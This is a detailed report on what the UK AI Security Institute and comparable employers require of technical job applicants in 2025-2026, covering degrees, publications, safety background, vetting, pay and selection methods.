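# Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute without a PhD or an AI safety background

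## What do AISI's job adverts require, and what do they leave out?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies the risks of the most advanced AI systems and tests those systems, sometimes before their release. The government launched it at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of concern: cyber attacks, science that could be used for weapons as well as medicine, crime, AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, the strain that widespread AI may put on society, and the use of AI to manipulate people. Technical staff build and run tests in these areas, look for ways to reduce the risks, and report to officials,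 AI companies and other governments. They come from machine learning, engineering and AI safety, but also from cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences, which is probably one reason the adverts differ so much.

Two job titles recur in AISI's adverts, research scientist and research engineer. AISI defines them most clearly in its September 2026 advert for the *Misuse Red Team* (a red team tests a system by looking for its weaknesses). Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. Research engineers build the systems and code that run those experiments at scale, and are responsible for speed, reliability and reproducibility. Staff can combine the two jobs or alternate between them, and AISI often recruits for both in a single advert. It advertises separately for software engineers, who maintain the shared tools and computing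 infrastructure.

### How to read a criterion

An AISI job advert can treat a credential in four ways. It can make the credential essential, as the June 2026 *Research Assistant* advert does with a completed bachelor's degree. It can list the credential as desirable, which means it helps but isn't required. It can also give the credential as an example of how to meet a different requirement. In the April 2026 *Research Scientist, AISI* advert, the essential criterion is research excellence, and peer-reviewed papers are one way to show it. Finally, the advert can leave the credential out.

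The absence of a requirement matters more in some adverts than in others. In the April 2026 campaign AISI states, in line with Civil Service Commission rules, that its list contains all the selection criteria. A doctorate is not on that list, so selectors have no formal ground to reject an applicant for lacking one, though they may well accept one as evidence of research ability. Other adverts are less strict than their headings suggest. In both Red Team adverts of September 2026 AISI says the experience it lists is a set of examples, not a checklist, and in one of them that notice appears directly above a list of "Essential Requirements".

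### Research posts in 2026

AISI is plainest about formal qualifications in its *Control Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026. "We are less interested in credentials as such," AISI writes, adding that a first-author conference paper or a computer science degree is welcome but not necessary, and that neither can replace the skills listed earlier in the advert.

Candidates must be able to design and run machine learning experiments on frontier models (the most capable available), write code that other people can reuse, and judge whether an experiment supports a claim about safety. For the last of these, AISI wants an understanding of why AI safety is hard, "or a clear appetite to get up to speed fast". A safety fellowship (a fixed-term training programme in safety research) and familiarity with the literature are desirable. Good research writing counts in any medium, including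 an unusually good social media thread. The desirable list also includes olympiad-level results and highly competitive courses, which are effectively credentials.

The Misuse Red Team advert had the same deadline, and both teams belong to AISI's wider Red Team. But in this advert AISI lists "peer-reviewed publications in top-tier ML conferences or journals" among the signs of a good fit, and describes a strong publication record as the typical evidence for a research scientist. The advert does not mention a degree. Experience of alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, is only an extra that strong candidates may have, and a background in broader language-model research is acceptable. Published papers were therefore optional for one post and close to expected for the other, so individual teams seem to set much of this wording themselves.

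A third Red Team group had different requirements for its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posts, which closed on 31 March 2026. Applicants had to have completed at least one substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment, with experiments on frontier language models. They also needed at least a year of professional Python programming. First-author papers at the leading conferences were desirable. AISI did not mention a degree or specify that the project had to be paid, supervised or published. A self-taught programmer with this experience could therefore meet the requirements, but even a machine learning professor would need to have done a project in one of these areas.

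AISI was more flexible about both kinds of background in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for the Model Transparency team, which closed on 7 June 2026. Both jobs require a record of relevant, high-quality work, which can include blog posts and other public contributions as well as papers. AISI asks for either expertise in technical AI safety or broader experience of research and development on frontier language models. For scientists, familiarity with alignment research and a place on MATS, a mentored safety fellowship, are useful signals but not requirements. Scientists must still be able to read research critically and find weaknesses in safety claims. Engineers need to write production-quality Python and have experience of language models at scale. AISI expects people in either job to direct AI agents and check the agents' work.

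In its general Research Scientist advert of April 2026, AISI asks for a strong background in machine learning, AI or a closely related field. Evidence of research excellence is essential, and can be papers, technical reports or "equivalent outputs". Research experience in AI safety is desirable but not required. The advert doesn't require a degree either, but in practice a candidate without a doctorate or a comparable body of original research would have little evidence of research excellence to offer.

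### Engineers and specialists

The engineering adverts require much less background. The essential criteria in the companion advert of April 2026, *Research Engineer, AISI*, include software engineering, modern machine learning frameworks and experiments at scale. Safety research and published work are only desirable, and open-source code counts alongside publications. For the *Research Engineer* post in the Societal Impacts team, which closed on 21 June 2026, candidates need to know Python and some data, machine learning or web engineering, understand enough machine learning to follow recent papers, and be interested in how AI affects society. AI safety is one of several desirable specialisms for that post, along with criminology and economics. The *Software Engineer* advert for the Core Technology team, also from mid-2026, doesn't mention degrees, papers or safety research. AISI selects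 for that post on coding, communication, teamwork and problem-solving.

In its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert, which closed on 19 July 2026, AISI tells applicants, "You don't need to be a career security specialist." "Security" here means computer security, which is easily confused with AI safety. AISI ranks engineering ability, instinct and trajectory above a long security CV. It doesn't require a background in AI safety either, but it looks for people who take seriously where frontier AI is heading, and a practical understanding of AI risks may count in a candidate's favour.

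Biology is the field where AISI still asks for a doctorate, though not in every advert. The advert for *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed on 6 September 2026, required a PhD in virology, microbiology or a related field, "or equivalent practical experience". It also required experience of assessing biosecurity risk. Familiarity with AI safety frameworks was only desirable, and the virologist did not need to be a machine learning researcher. The advert for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which had the same deadline, did not name a PhD. It asked for deep, hands-on work with biological AI models and a sound grasp of molecular biology or a related field.

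The Research Assistant job, one of the most junior posts, has the firmest degree requirement of 2026. It is a six-month contract in the Human Influence team, assisting with experiments on how chatbots influence people, and it requires a completed bachelor's degree in a relevant field. Enrolment on a master's or doctoral programme is desirable, but equivalent years in industry are accepted in place of enrolment. By contrast, people without a degree can apply to lead research on the Control Red Team.

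### How the wording changed from 2025

In May 2025 a jobs board carried an advert for a *Research Scientist* on the Post-Training Team, still under the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute. The advert listed a record of empirical work in machine learning among the signs of a good fit, and gave a "PhD in a technical field" or papers at leading conferences as examples. Knowledge of AI safety research, however, was one of fourteen required areas, and AISI said its lists contained all the criteria for interview. The engineer's version of the advert, in a set of 2025 AI Security Institute listings on another jobs board, had the same phrase about the PhD and the same item on safety research.

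By 2026, adverts for machine learning posts no longer mentioned a doctorate. The Control Red Team advert also described knowledge of safety as something a new recruit could pick up quickly. But the requirements did not loosen steadily. The alignment advert of March 2026 required a finished research project, whereas the Post-Training Team had asked only for knowledge a year earlier.

The two most comparable adverts show the opposite change. AISI recruited for its Safeguard Analysis Team in 2025 and its Misuse Red Team in 2026, both times seeking expertise in attacks on language models and protections against them. In 2025 it did not mention publications, said it was keen to hire security researchers from outside AI, and told readers to treat even the "required" experience as examples. In 2026 it also wanted peer-reviewed papers. Across this handful of adverts from different teams, PhDs have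 become less prominent in the wording, but there are too few adverts to show a general policy.

### Testing "no PhD and no safety background needed"

The table compares the adverts. "Example" means AISI offers the item as one way to show something else. Dates are closing dates where AISI gave one.

| Date | Role | Degree | Publications | Safety background | Accepted substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
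| May 2025 | Post-Training scientist | Example: PhD | Example | Essential: knowledge of safety research | PhD or papers, either one |
| 2025 | Safeguards scientist or engineer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Example | Security work outside AI |
| March 2026 | Alignment scientist or engineer | Not mentioned | Desirable | Essential: one completed project | A project in AI security counts |
| April 2026 | General scientist | Not mentioned | Example | Desirable | Technical reports or equivalent |
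| April 2026 | General engineer | Not mentioned | Desirable | Desirable | Open-source code in place of papers |
| June 2026 | Research assistant | Essential: bachelor's | Desirable | Desirable | Industry years for postgraduate study only |
| June 2026 | Model Transparency scientist or engineer | Not mentioned | Example | One of two routes in | Blog posts; broader language-model research |
| June 2026 | Societal Impacts engineer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Desirable | Other specialisms, such as economics |
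| Mid-2026 | Core Technology software engineer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None needed |
| July 2026 | Security engineer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Desirable: understanding of AI risks | Engineering ability for a security career |
| September 2026 | Virologist | Essential: PhD or equivalent | Not mentioned | Desirable; biosecurity experience essential | Practical experience for the PhD |
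| September 2026 | Biological models scientist | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Desirable | None stated |
| September 2026 | Control scientist or engineer | Expressly optional | Expressly optional | Understanding essential; fellowship desirable | Appetite to learn fast |
| September 2026 | Misuse scientist or engineer | Not mentioned | Example of a good fit | Desirable | Broader language-model research |

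The summary is nearly right about the doctorate for 2026. Only the virologist's advert lists a PhD among its requirements, and it accepts practical experience instead. But most scientist posts require evidence of original research, and several years of doctoral work are a common way to acquire it. People without a PhD therefore have a real chance if they did research in a company, in a fellowship or on their own, but a much smaller one if they have done none.

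Whether candidates need a safety background depends on the job. The Core Technology software engineer and general scientist jobs don't require one, and the security engineer, Societal Impacts engineer and general research engineer jobs effectively don't either. Model Transparency and Misuse candidates can do without one if they have done solid work on language models. Control candidates can be new to safety if they are strong experimenters and want to learn the subject. The alignment posts do require a safety background.

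The phrase "without a PhD or an AI safety background" describes AISI's engineers well and its scientists loosely. It also covers only the minimum requirements. Where AISI calls papers or safety work desirable, an applicant without them may meet every essential criterion and still lose a close contest to someone who has them.

Two open calls state fewer requirements than any of the adverts. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, online in late November 2026, invites cyber security experts and software engineers of all levels and states no requirement for degrees, papers or safety work. The Red Team's *Expression of Interest*, from September 2026, is just as open to research engineers and scientists. Neither call is a vacancy, and AISI's recruiters promise only to get in touch if a suitable role comes up.

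### Vetting, residence and nationality

AISI also screens candidates for security. Its standard terms require a criminal record check and the government's baseline personnel security standard before anyone can start, and it strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check. Some posts require a higher level of clearance, either Security Clearance (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV), which allows access to the most sensitive work.

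Vetting usually requires recent UK residence, because officials need a history they can examine. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, gives the usual minimum as two years for a Counter Terrorism Check or SC, and ten years for DV. Individual adverts can be stricter. The security engineer needs SC and should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The virologist and the biological models scientist need both SC and DV, which means about ten years of residence. Applicants do not need to hold clearance already, because AISI sponsors successful candidates through the process, but sponsorship does not remove the residence requirement.

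Nationality rules also vary by post. AISI says on its careers page that it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor visas, while applicants for non-technical roles must meet the ordinary civil service rules. Those rules broadly admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and Europeans with settled or pre-settled status. Both jobs in the April 2026 campaign were technical, but AISI still applied the civil service rules and offered no visa sponsorship. An American researcher who needed a visa was ineligible for that campaign but could have applied to the Control Red Team five months later.

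The tightest nationality limits are in chemical and biological work. For a 2025 *Research Scientist* post in that team, AISI accepted only people who could meet the DV criteria, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". For its 2026 *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* post, AISI considers only UK nationals, including those with a second citizenship. That advert has no degree or AI safety requirement, and AISI tells applicants that they don't need to be researchers.

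## Why might a government institute put demonstrated skill before degrees?

AISI's leaders have said a lot about why hiring is difficult but very little about degrees. AISI came closest to an explanation in its Control Red Team advert, where it said it cares less about credentials than skills. Most other explanations are inferences from officials' general comments about recruitment.

### What AISI and its staff have said

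The original argument for the institute was that government lacked expertise. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament in November 2023, governments could not make effective AI policy without understanding the technology better, and nobody outside the leading companies could verify the companies' own safety tests. Some tests also required secret national security knowledge. The government therefore needed its own technical staff.

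When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in June 2023, he found only one frontier AI researcher in the whole department. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience and had paused a PhD to join. "We need more Nitarshans!" Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's first progress report (2023). He measured the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which reached 50 by September. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) called this total the organisation's core performance indicator and put it at 168 years. By this measure, four years of training large models at a company would presumably count for as much as four years of doctoral research on them.

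Hogarth still valued academic distinction. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), he noted that the research team and its partners had published hundreds of papers at top conferences, and he recommended a new recruit's doctoral thesis to readers. Two of the first three research directors held posts at Oxford. The early team wanted experience at the frontier, and many people who had it were also academics.

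In the same report, Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join had been the hardest part of building the team, because pay had "ballooned" and the top AI organisations also offered prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. Jade Leung, the recruit with the thesis and now AISI's chief technology officer, took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI. She told TIME magazine in *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) that a body that represents the public should decide how to govern AI.

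Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, gave a different reason for joining. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that technical work close to policy was badly short of people, especially senior researchers. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave, he recommended the institute to people early in their careers, who would have world-class mentors, and also appealed for experienced research directors. Neither Leung nor Irving discussed degrees in these accounts. Dropping a degree requirement would also do little to fix Irving's main worry, the shortage of senior people, since senior researchers can usually point to years of work whether or not they have a doctorate.

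### What outsiders infer

The closest outside arguments are about the United States. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of AI specialists at private-sector salaries, and that people outside government usually have the most current expertise. It proposes a system for bringing experts in during a crisis. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* argues that slow federal procedures deter qualified candidates, and proposes better assessments. Neither is specifically about doctorates, but both suggest reasons AISI might give them less weight.

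One likely reason is that AI companies can easily spot candidates with a doctorate from a famous laboratory and a list of conference papers, and AISI will struggle to outbid those companies. It has a better chance of hiring capable people whose ability is harder to see on a CV, provided it can recognise them.

Timing is probably another reason. Many people who completed a doctorate in 2026 began it around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their training may be excellent, but much of what AISI tests did not exist when they chose their subject.

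Some of AISI's work also produces results that are quick to check. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team that took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. An employer can see whether such an attack works without considering the attacker's education. The team's leader, Xander Davies, was 25, an age at which many researchers are still working on a doctorate. However, he had attended Harvard, so he isn't an example of someone without credentials.

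### How AISI pays technical staff

AISI's technical salaries run from £65,000 to £145,000. Each consists of a civil service base salary and a technical allowance, which is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. The AI Security Institute gave these rates in its call for cyber security experts and software engineers, online in late November 2026:

| Level | Total | Base salary | Technical allowance |
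|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 |

At Level 5, the base salary would be £63,165. The smallest allowance, £41,835, brings the total to £105,000, 66% above the base, and the largest brings it to £115,000, 82% above. AISI's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base, so the pension is less generous than it first appears. At Level 5 the contribution is about £18,300 a year, whereas the same rate on the full £105,000 would be about £30,400.

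In the Misuse Red Team advert two months earlier, the AI Security Institute offered the same totals with slightly lower base salaries. It later moved £1,545 from the allowance to the base at Level 5, which left take-home pay unchanged and raised the pension contribution by roughly £450.

AISI sets salaries by the scope of the role and relevant experience, and its published scale has no supplement for a doctorate. It also places these jobs outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists, because the work requires such specialised AI knowledge.

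Even so, companies can pay far more. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute's top salary below its senior leaders was then worth about $195,000, so a package of $2 million would be about ten times as much. This comparison is rough because the newspaper was describing some of the most sought-after people in the field, its figure was not specific to London, and such packages often include shares whose value can change. The gap may be much smaller for an ordinary engineer at a London AI company.

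### Appointment on merit

Civil service law affects how AISI can use a degree in hiring. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, departments must choose civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, defines merit in its *Recruitment Principles 2018* as appointing the best available person, judged against the published criteria. Fairness requires an objective, impartial process that treats candidates consistently, and openness requires the department to advertise the job publicly and let anyone apply. A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates and, if there is only one job, must offer it to whoever comes first.

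Under this rule, a department can still require a doctorate, as AISI's advert for a virologist does. Because the panel must stick to the published criteria, AISI has a reason to choose them carefully, but the rule doesn't explain why it leaves doctorates out.

The requirement for open competition doesn't cover everyone AISI hires, because the Civil Service Commission can exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment* explains that these exceptions are usually short-term. They include temporary posts and people with highly specialist skills, for up to two years at first.

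AISI asked the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for help in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI wanted people who had skills government lacked and who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission tried "class approvals", which let AISI make several exceptional appointments within agreed limits without asking permission for each one. It required candidates to have technical and behavioural interviews and AISI to report regularly on its appointments. The Commission later extended the arrangement. Its chief executive said this did not mean "lowering standards", and Leung said the process helped AISI compete for people in demand around the world.

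The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) records 15 appointments that AISI made using this freedom from April to September 2025. All were 24-month temporary appointments at director-level grade or pay, and they included research engineers, software engineers and a senior research scientist. The list leaves out lower-paid appointments, so the total may be higher. AISI did not have to run an open competition for these recruits, and the interviews were the main safeguard against a poor or biased choice. As regulator, the Commission chose tests of what candidates could do, though it might have accepted formal qualifications instead.

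### What the selection stages can reveal

The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews. The Control Red Team advert lists six possible stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview, a research interview and a final interview with senior leaders. The adverts don't describe the questions, so the purpose of each stage is partly a guess.

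The initial assessment probably shows what a candidate has done recently, since a degree may be ten years old but a CV and statement can describe a tool the candidate built last month. AISI may use AI to summarise applications and prioritise them against the published criteria, but people make the decisions. The screening call lets recruiters check that the candidate understands the job, and it may raise problems unrelated to ability, such as when the candidate can start.

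The technical assessment is the most direct substitute for a qualification. It can be a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and it shows whether candidates can write working code with today's tools, which neither a computer science degree nor a doctorate in theory can show. Take-home tests have become harder to interpret because AI tools can now write much of the code. AISI wants people who use those tools well, so it may be more useful to test whether candidates can find mistakes in the generated code. An interviewer can do this by asking them to explain the code and change it.

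In a research interview, the panel can give candidates an experiment they have never seen and ask what it proves. This skill matters at AISI because a test that finds no danger doesn't prove that a system is safe. A doctorate shows that examiners accepted a candidate's own conclusions. It is weaker evidence of how the candidate handles an unfamiliar problem, or how quickly they change their mind when someone points out an error.

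The behavioural interview covers teamwork and conduct at work, which universities rarely assess. The last interview may test commitment to the institute's purpose. Bloom, an AISI team leader writing in a personal capacity, said in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that more senior staff are more likely to be people who could work at a frontier company and have chosen not to. When a job pays well below the market, it is useful to know why a candidate wants it, and a degree doesn't show this.

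### Research on selection methods

Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century, usually by comparing candidates' scores with later ratings of their work. The correlation between the two is called predictive validity. A value of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known summary, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, in 1998. They combined the results of earlier reviews covering 85 years of research. Work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, had a validity of 0.54. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, had a validity of 0.51. The figure was 0.18 for years of job experience and 0.10 for years of education.

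Paul Sackett and colleagues revised many of these estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Employers usually have performance ratings only for the people they hired, whose scores tend to be more alike than those of all applicants, and this makes a test look less useful than it is. Earlier researchers had adjusted their figures upwards to compensate. Sackett and colleagues mainly argued that these adjustments were often too large, especially in studies that tested existing employees who had been hired by other means. Using smaller corrections, and newer data where available, they estimated 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and less than 0.1 for years of experience.

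So the advantage of interviews and work samples is smaller than it seemed in 1998, but still considerable. It supports AISI's use of coding tests and planned interviews, provided that interviewers ask each candidate comparable questions. An informal conversation with a senior leader has a weaker record.

These figures come mostly from ordinary jobs, where a supervisor can judge performance within months. Good research may take years to recognise, and a few people often produce much of it. The education figure measures years of schooling across many occupations, so it doesn't show how a doctorate in machine learning compares with a master's in the same subject. A doctoral thesis is also itself a very long work sample. The research is therefore a better guide to hiring engineers, whose work a short test can imitate, than to hiring scientists who must choose the questions.

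### An invented example

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 30 of them can do it. The employer must decide whom to interview without knowing which 30. All the numbers in this example are made up.

The first option is to interview only people with a doctorate. Eighteen of the 30 capable applicants have one, and so do 20 of the other 70. That leaves 38 people to interview, of whom 47% are capable. The second option is to interview only people who pass a skills test, which 24 of the capable applicants and 14 of the others do. That also leaves 38 people, but 63% of them are capable, so the test leads to interviews with six more capable applicants than the doctorate filter does.

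The doctorate is still informative in this example, since it raises the proportion of capable people from 30% to 47%. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, requiring both would leave about 18 people, of whom about 14 (78%) would be capable. But the employer would have turned away more than half of the 30 capable applicants.

The result also depends heavily on who holds doctorates. If only 10 of the 70 unsuitable applicants had one, the doctorate filter would leave 28 people, 64% of them capable, which is a slightly higher share than the test gives. But it would still miss 12 capable applicants, while the test would miss six. An employer with hundreds of strong applicants might accept that loss, but one that struggles to fill its posts probably shouldn't.

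### The case for a doctorate filter

An employer can check a doctorate with almost no effort, but someone has to write a skills test, mark it and replace it when the questions leak. If each test in the example took an hour to mark, marking would take 100 hours to save six capable people, or about 17 hours for each. A strong candidate with a job and several offers may also refuse a long home test, and AISI's hiring process already has more stages than people who expect to be hired within a week are used to.

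A doctorate is also evidence of things that no short test can measure. Its holder has usually spent three years or more on a problem without a known answer, recovered from failed experiments, and defended the conclusions to experts. This experience is close to what AISI wants from a research scientist, and it is harder to produce with an AI tool than a coding exercise is. For a software engineer, a doctorate may have little to do with the job.

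These advantages are good reasons to give weight to a doctorate but weaker reasons to require one, because people can also do several years of independent research at a company or non-profit, and a recruiter can read that work too. Reading it takes longer than checking for a doctorate, so the case for requiring one is strongest when an employer has far more applicants than it has time to assess.

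## How do AI companies, safety non-profits and universities treat the same credentials?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, rarely insist on a doctorate in their 2026 job adverts. Where they name one, they usually add "or equivalent experience", so a candidate can offer years of relevant work instead, and the employer decides how much is enough. These companies probably have enough applicants to be tempted to filter by doctorate, because they are famous and pay well. In January 2026 Anthropic offered at least £250,000 for a London safety job, £105,000 more than AISI's highest technical salary.

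### Safety teams at the companies

The fairest comparison is between posts on AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to get round its safeguards. AISI's Control Red Team played down degrees and accepted newcomers to safety who would learn quickly. Anthropic was also hiring for control research in London in January 2026. It told candidates they did not need "formal certifications or education credentials", but the same advert required a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. It also asked for solid engineering experience, some involvement in empirical AI research and "some familiarity" with technical safety research. The May copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist* advert for that team had much the same main requirements.

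Google DeepMind was stricter about experience, but not about degrees. Its advert for *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) describes a San Francisco job monitoring AI agents and building controls for them. The minimum qualifications include a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, work in frontier AI research and development, and experience of the risks of frontier models. Someone fresh from a machine learning doctorate could lack both kinds of frontier experience, while a person without a degree who had spent two years on a frontier company's risk team might well qualify.

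Google DeepMind and AISI have similar requirements for engineers. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advert for a London post, requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine learning work, and some time spent working with researchers. Safety research is preferred but not required, as in AISI's general engineering advert three months earlier.

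OpenAI's hiring criteria vary as much from team to team as AISI's do. OpenAI names no degree in its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* post, online in September 2026, and tells applicants, "You don't need prior safety or alignment experience." It also welcomes people who have only recently decided that safety matters. In its *Researcher, Alignment* post, online in November, it looks for a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and a deep understanding of alignment techniques. In its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* post, it looks for at least two years in AI safety and a "Ph.D. or other degree", which any relevant degree satisfies. OpenAI introduces all three lists with "You might thrive in this role if you", so they describe a good fit rather than strict minimums.

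The table sets these safety posts beside the nearest AISI ones. All the adverts are from 2026.

| Employer | Post | Degree | Safety background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | General scientist | Not mentioned | Desirable |
| OpenAI | Alignment scientist or engineer | PhD or equivalent research experience | Deep understanding of alignment methods |
| Google DeepMind | Loss of control scientist | Bachelor's or equivalent | Experience of frontier model risk |
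| AISI | General engineer | Not mentioned | Desirable |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent | Preferred |
| AISI | Control scientist or engineer | Expressly optional | Understanding, or appetite to learn |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent | Some familiarity |
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | Not mentioned | Expressly optional |
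| OpenAI | Frontier risk researcher | PhD or other degree | Two years or more |

### Other research teams

Safety teams do not seem to be stricter or more lenient about degrees than the rest of these companies. In July 2026, Google DeepMind advertised two London scientist jobs outside its safety teams, six days apart. *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026) required either a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent practical experience, as well as research that had contributed to peer-reviewed publications. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results.) *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) required only a bachelor's or master's degree or equivalent experience, and listed a doctorate as preferred.

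OpenAI is also more interested in subject experience for this kind of work. It wants a background in reinforcement learning research for its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* post and strong machine learning engineering for its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* post.

Credential requirements depend more on a job's seniority than on whether it involves safety research. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) requires a doctorate or equivalent experience, six years in machine learning and at least one paper at a recognised venue, while five years of safety work is preferred but not required. So even for a senior safety job, Google DeepMind will consider a machine learning expert who has never worked on safety, much as AISI did for its general scientist posts.

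### Why universities keep the doctorate

In universities, a doctorate affects who can supervise students, win grants and move up a pay grade. Lecturers supervise doctoral students, and universities generally expect supervisors to have a doctorate themselves. Funders often restrict grants to people in lecturer-level posts and judge them on a research record that usually starts with a thesis. Many British universities employ people as research assistants until they finish a doctorate, then promote them to research associate, the standard postdoctoral grade.

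These reasons don't apply to AISI. It doesn't award degrees, and its scientists don't have to win grants to pay for their own posts because the government funds it directly. The reasons don't apply to companies either, which probably explains much of the difference between their job adverts and academic ones.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, falls in between. Five of the eight vacancies it listed in early December 2026 were for researchers (The Alan Turing Institute, 2026). Four of those were for senior scientists, and the fifth used the university grades of research associate and senior research associate.

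In its advert for the *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* post, The Alan Turing Institute accepts "equivalent experience" in place of a doctorate but also requires a strong record of winning significant external funding. Researchers at AI companies seldom apply for grants, so this requirement may exclude many of those who would otherwise qualify through equivalent experience.

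The Alan Turing Institute is more flexible about engineers. It asked for a master's degree, or an equivalent qualification or experience, for a one-year post building AI agents to protect critical infrastructure, which closed to applications in September 2026. Candidates could prove their research ability with papers, technical reports or open-source code, the same substitutes that AISI accepts, but they still had to supply a list of publications.

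### Non-profits and safety fellowships

At least one safety non-profit in California lists no degree requirement for research engineers and welcomes software engineers who are new to machine learning. It assesses applicants with a timed programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. A week's trial shows much more about an applicant than a coding test, but it is hard to fit around an existing job.

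Safety fellowships extend the same idea to several months. MATS, the best known, pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies, non-profits and AISI for 10 to 12 weeks of research. It does not require earlier safety experience and compares part of its application process to approaching PhD supervisors. MATS says applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those on the experimental track who get far enough also take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, often after interviews and further tests.

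In practice, a beginner has little chance of getting into MATS. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, describes some tangible research output as effectively a requirement. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

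The same analysis gives the formula that MATS used to shortlist applicants for experimental work, with language models doing the grading:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants both score 8 out of 10 on everything, the one with direct experience gets 8.0 overall and the one with distant experience gets 6.4. Even a perfect 10 for research would raise the second applicant only to 7.0. This would put an excellent physicist at a large disadvantage, but it isn't quite a penalty for lacking a safety background, because ordinary machine learning work may count as a close match for some projects.

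The formula does not include a term for a doctorate, and most fellows have not had one. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 10% of that winter's fellows held a PhD and 48% were still studying for a degree. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the pseudonymous utilistrutil (2024) reported that 20% of alumni had a PhD when they took part, 40% had a master's and 40% had a bachelor's.

The applicants seem to have become more academic since then. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share educated to doctoral level rises from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth. MATS concludes that formal credentials are becoming less common, which contradicts those figures. Its figures for the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, show only 8% at doctoral level, but they add up to 75%, so they can't establish whether credentials are becoming less common.

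MATS says that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. *Apply to MATS 9.0* lists AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among their employers. Some would have entered the field anyway. When asked what they might otherwise have done, 24% of the winter 2023–24 fellows chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one, though they could give more than one answer.

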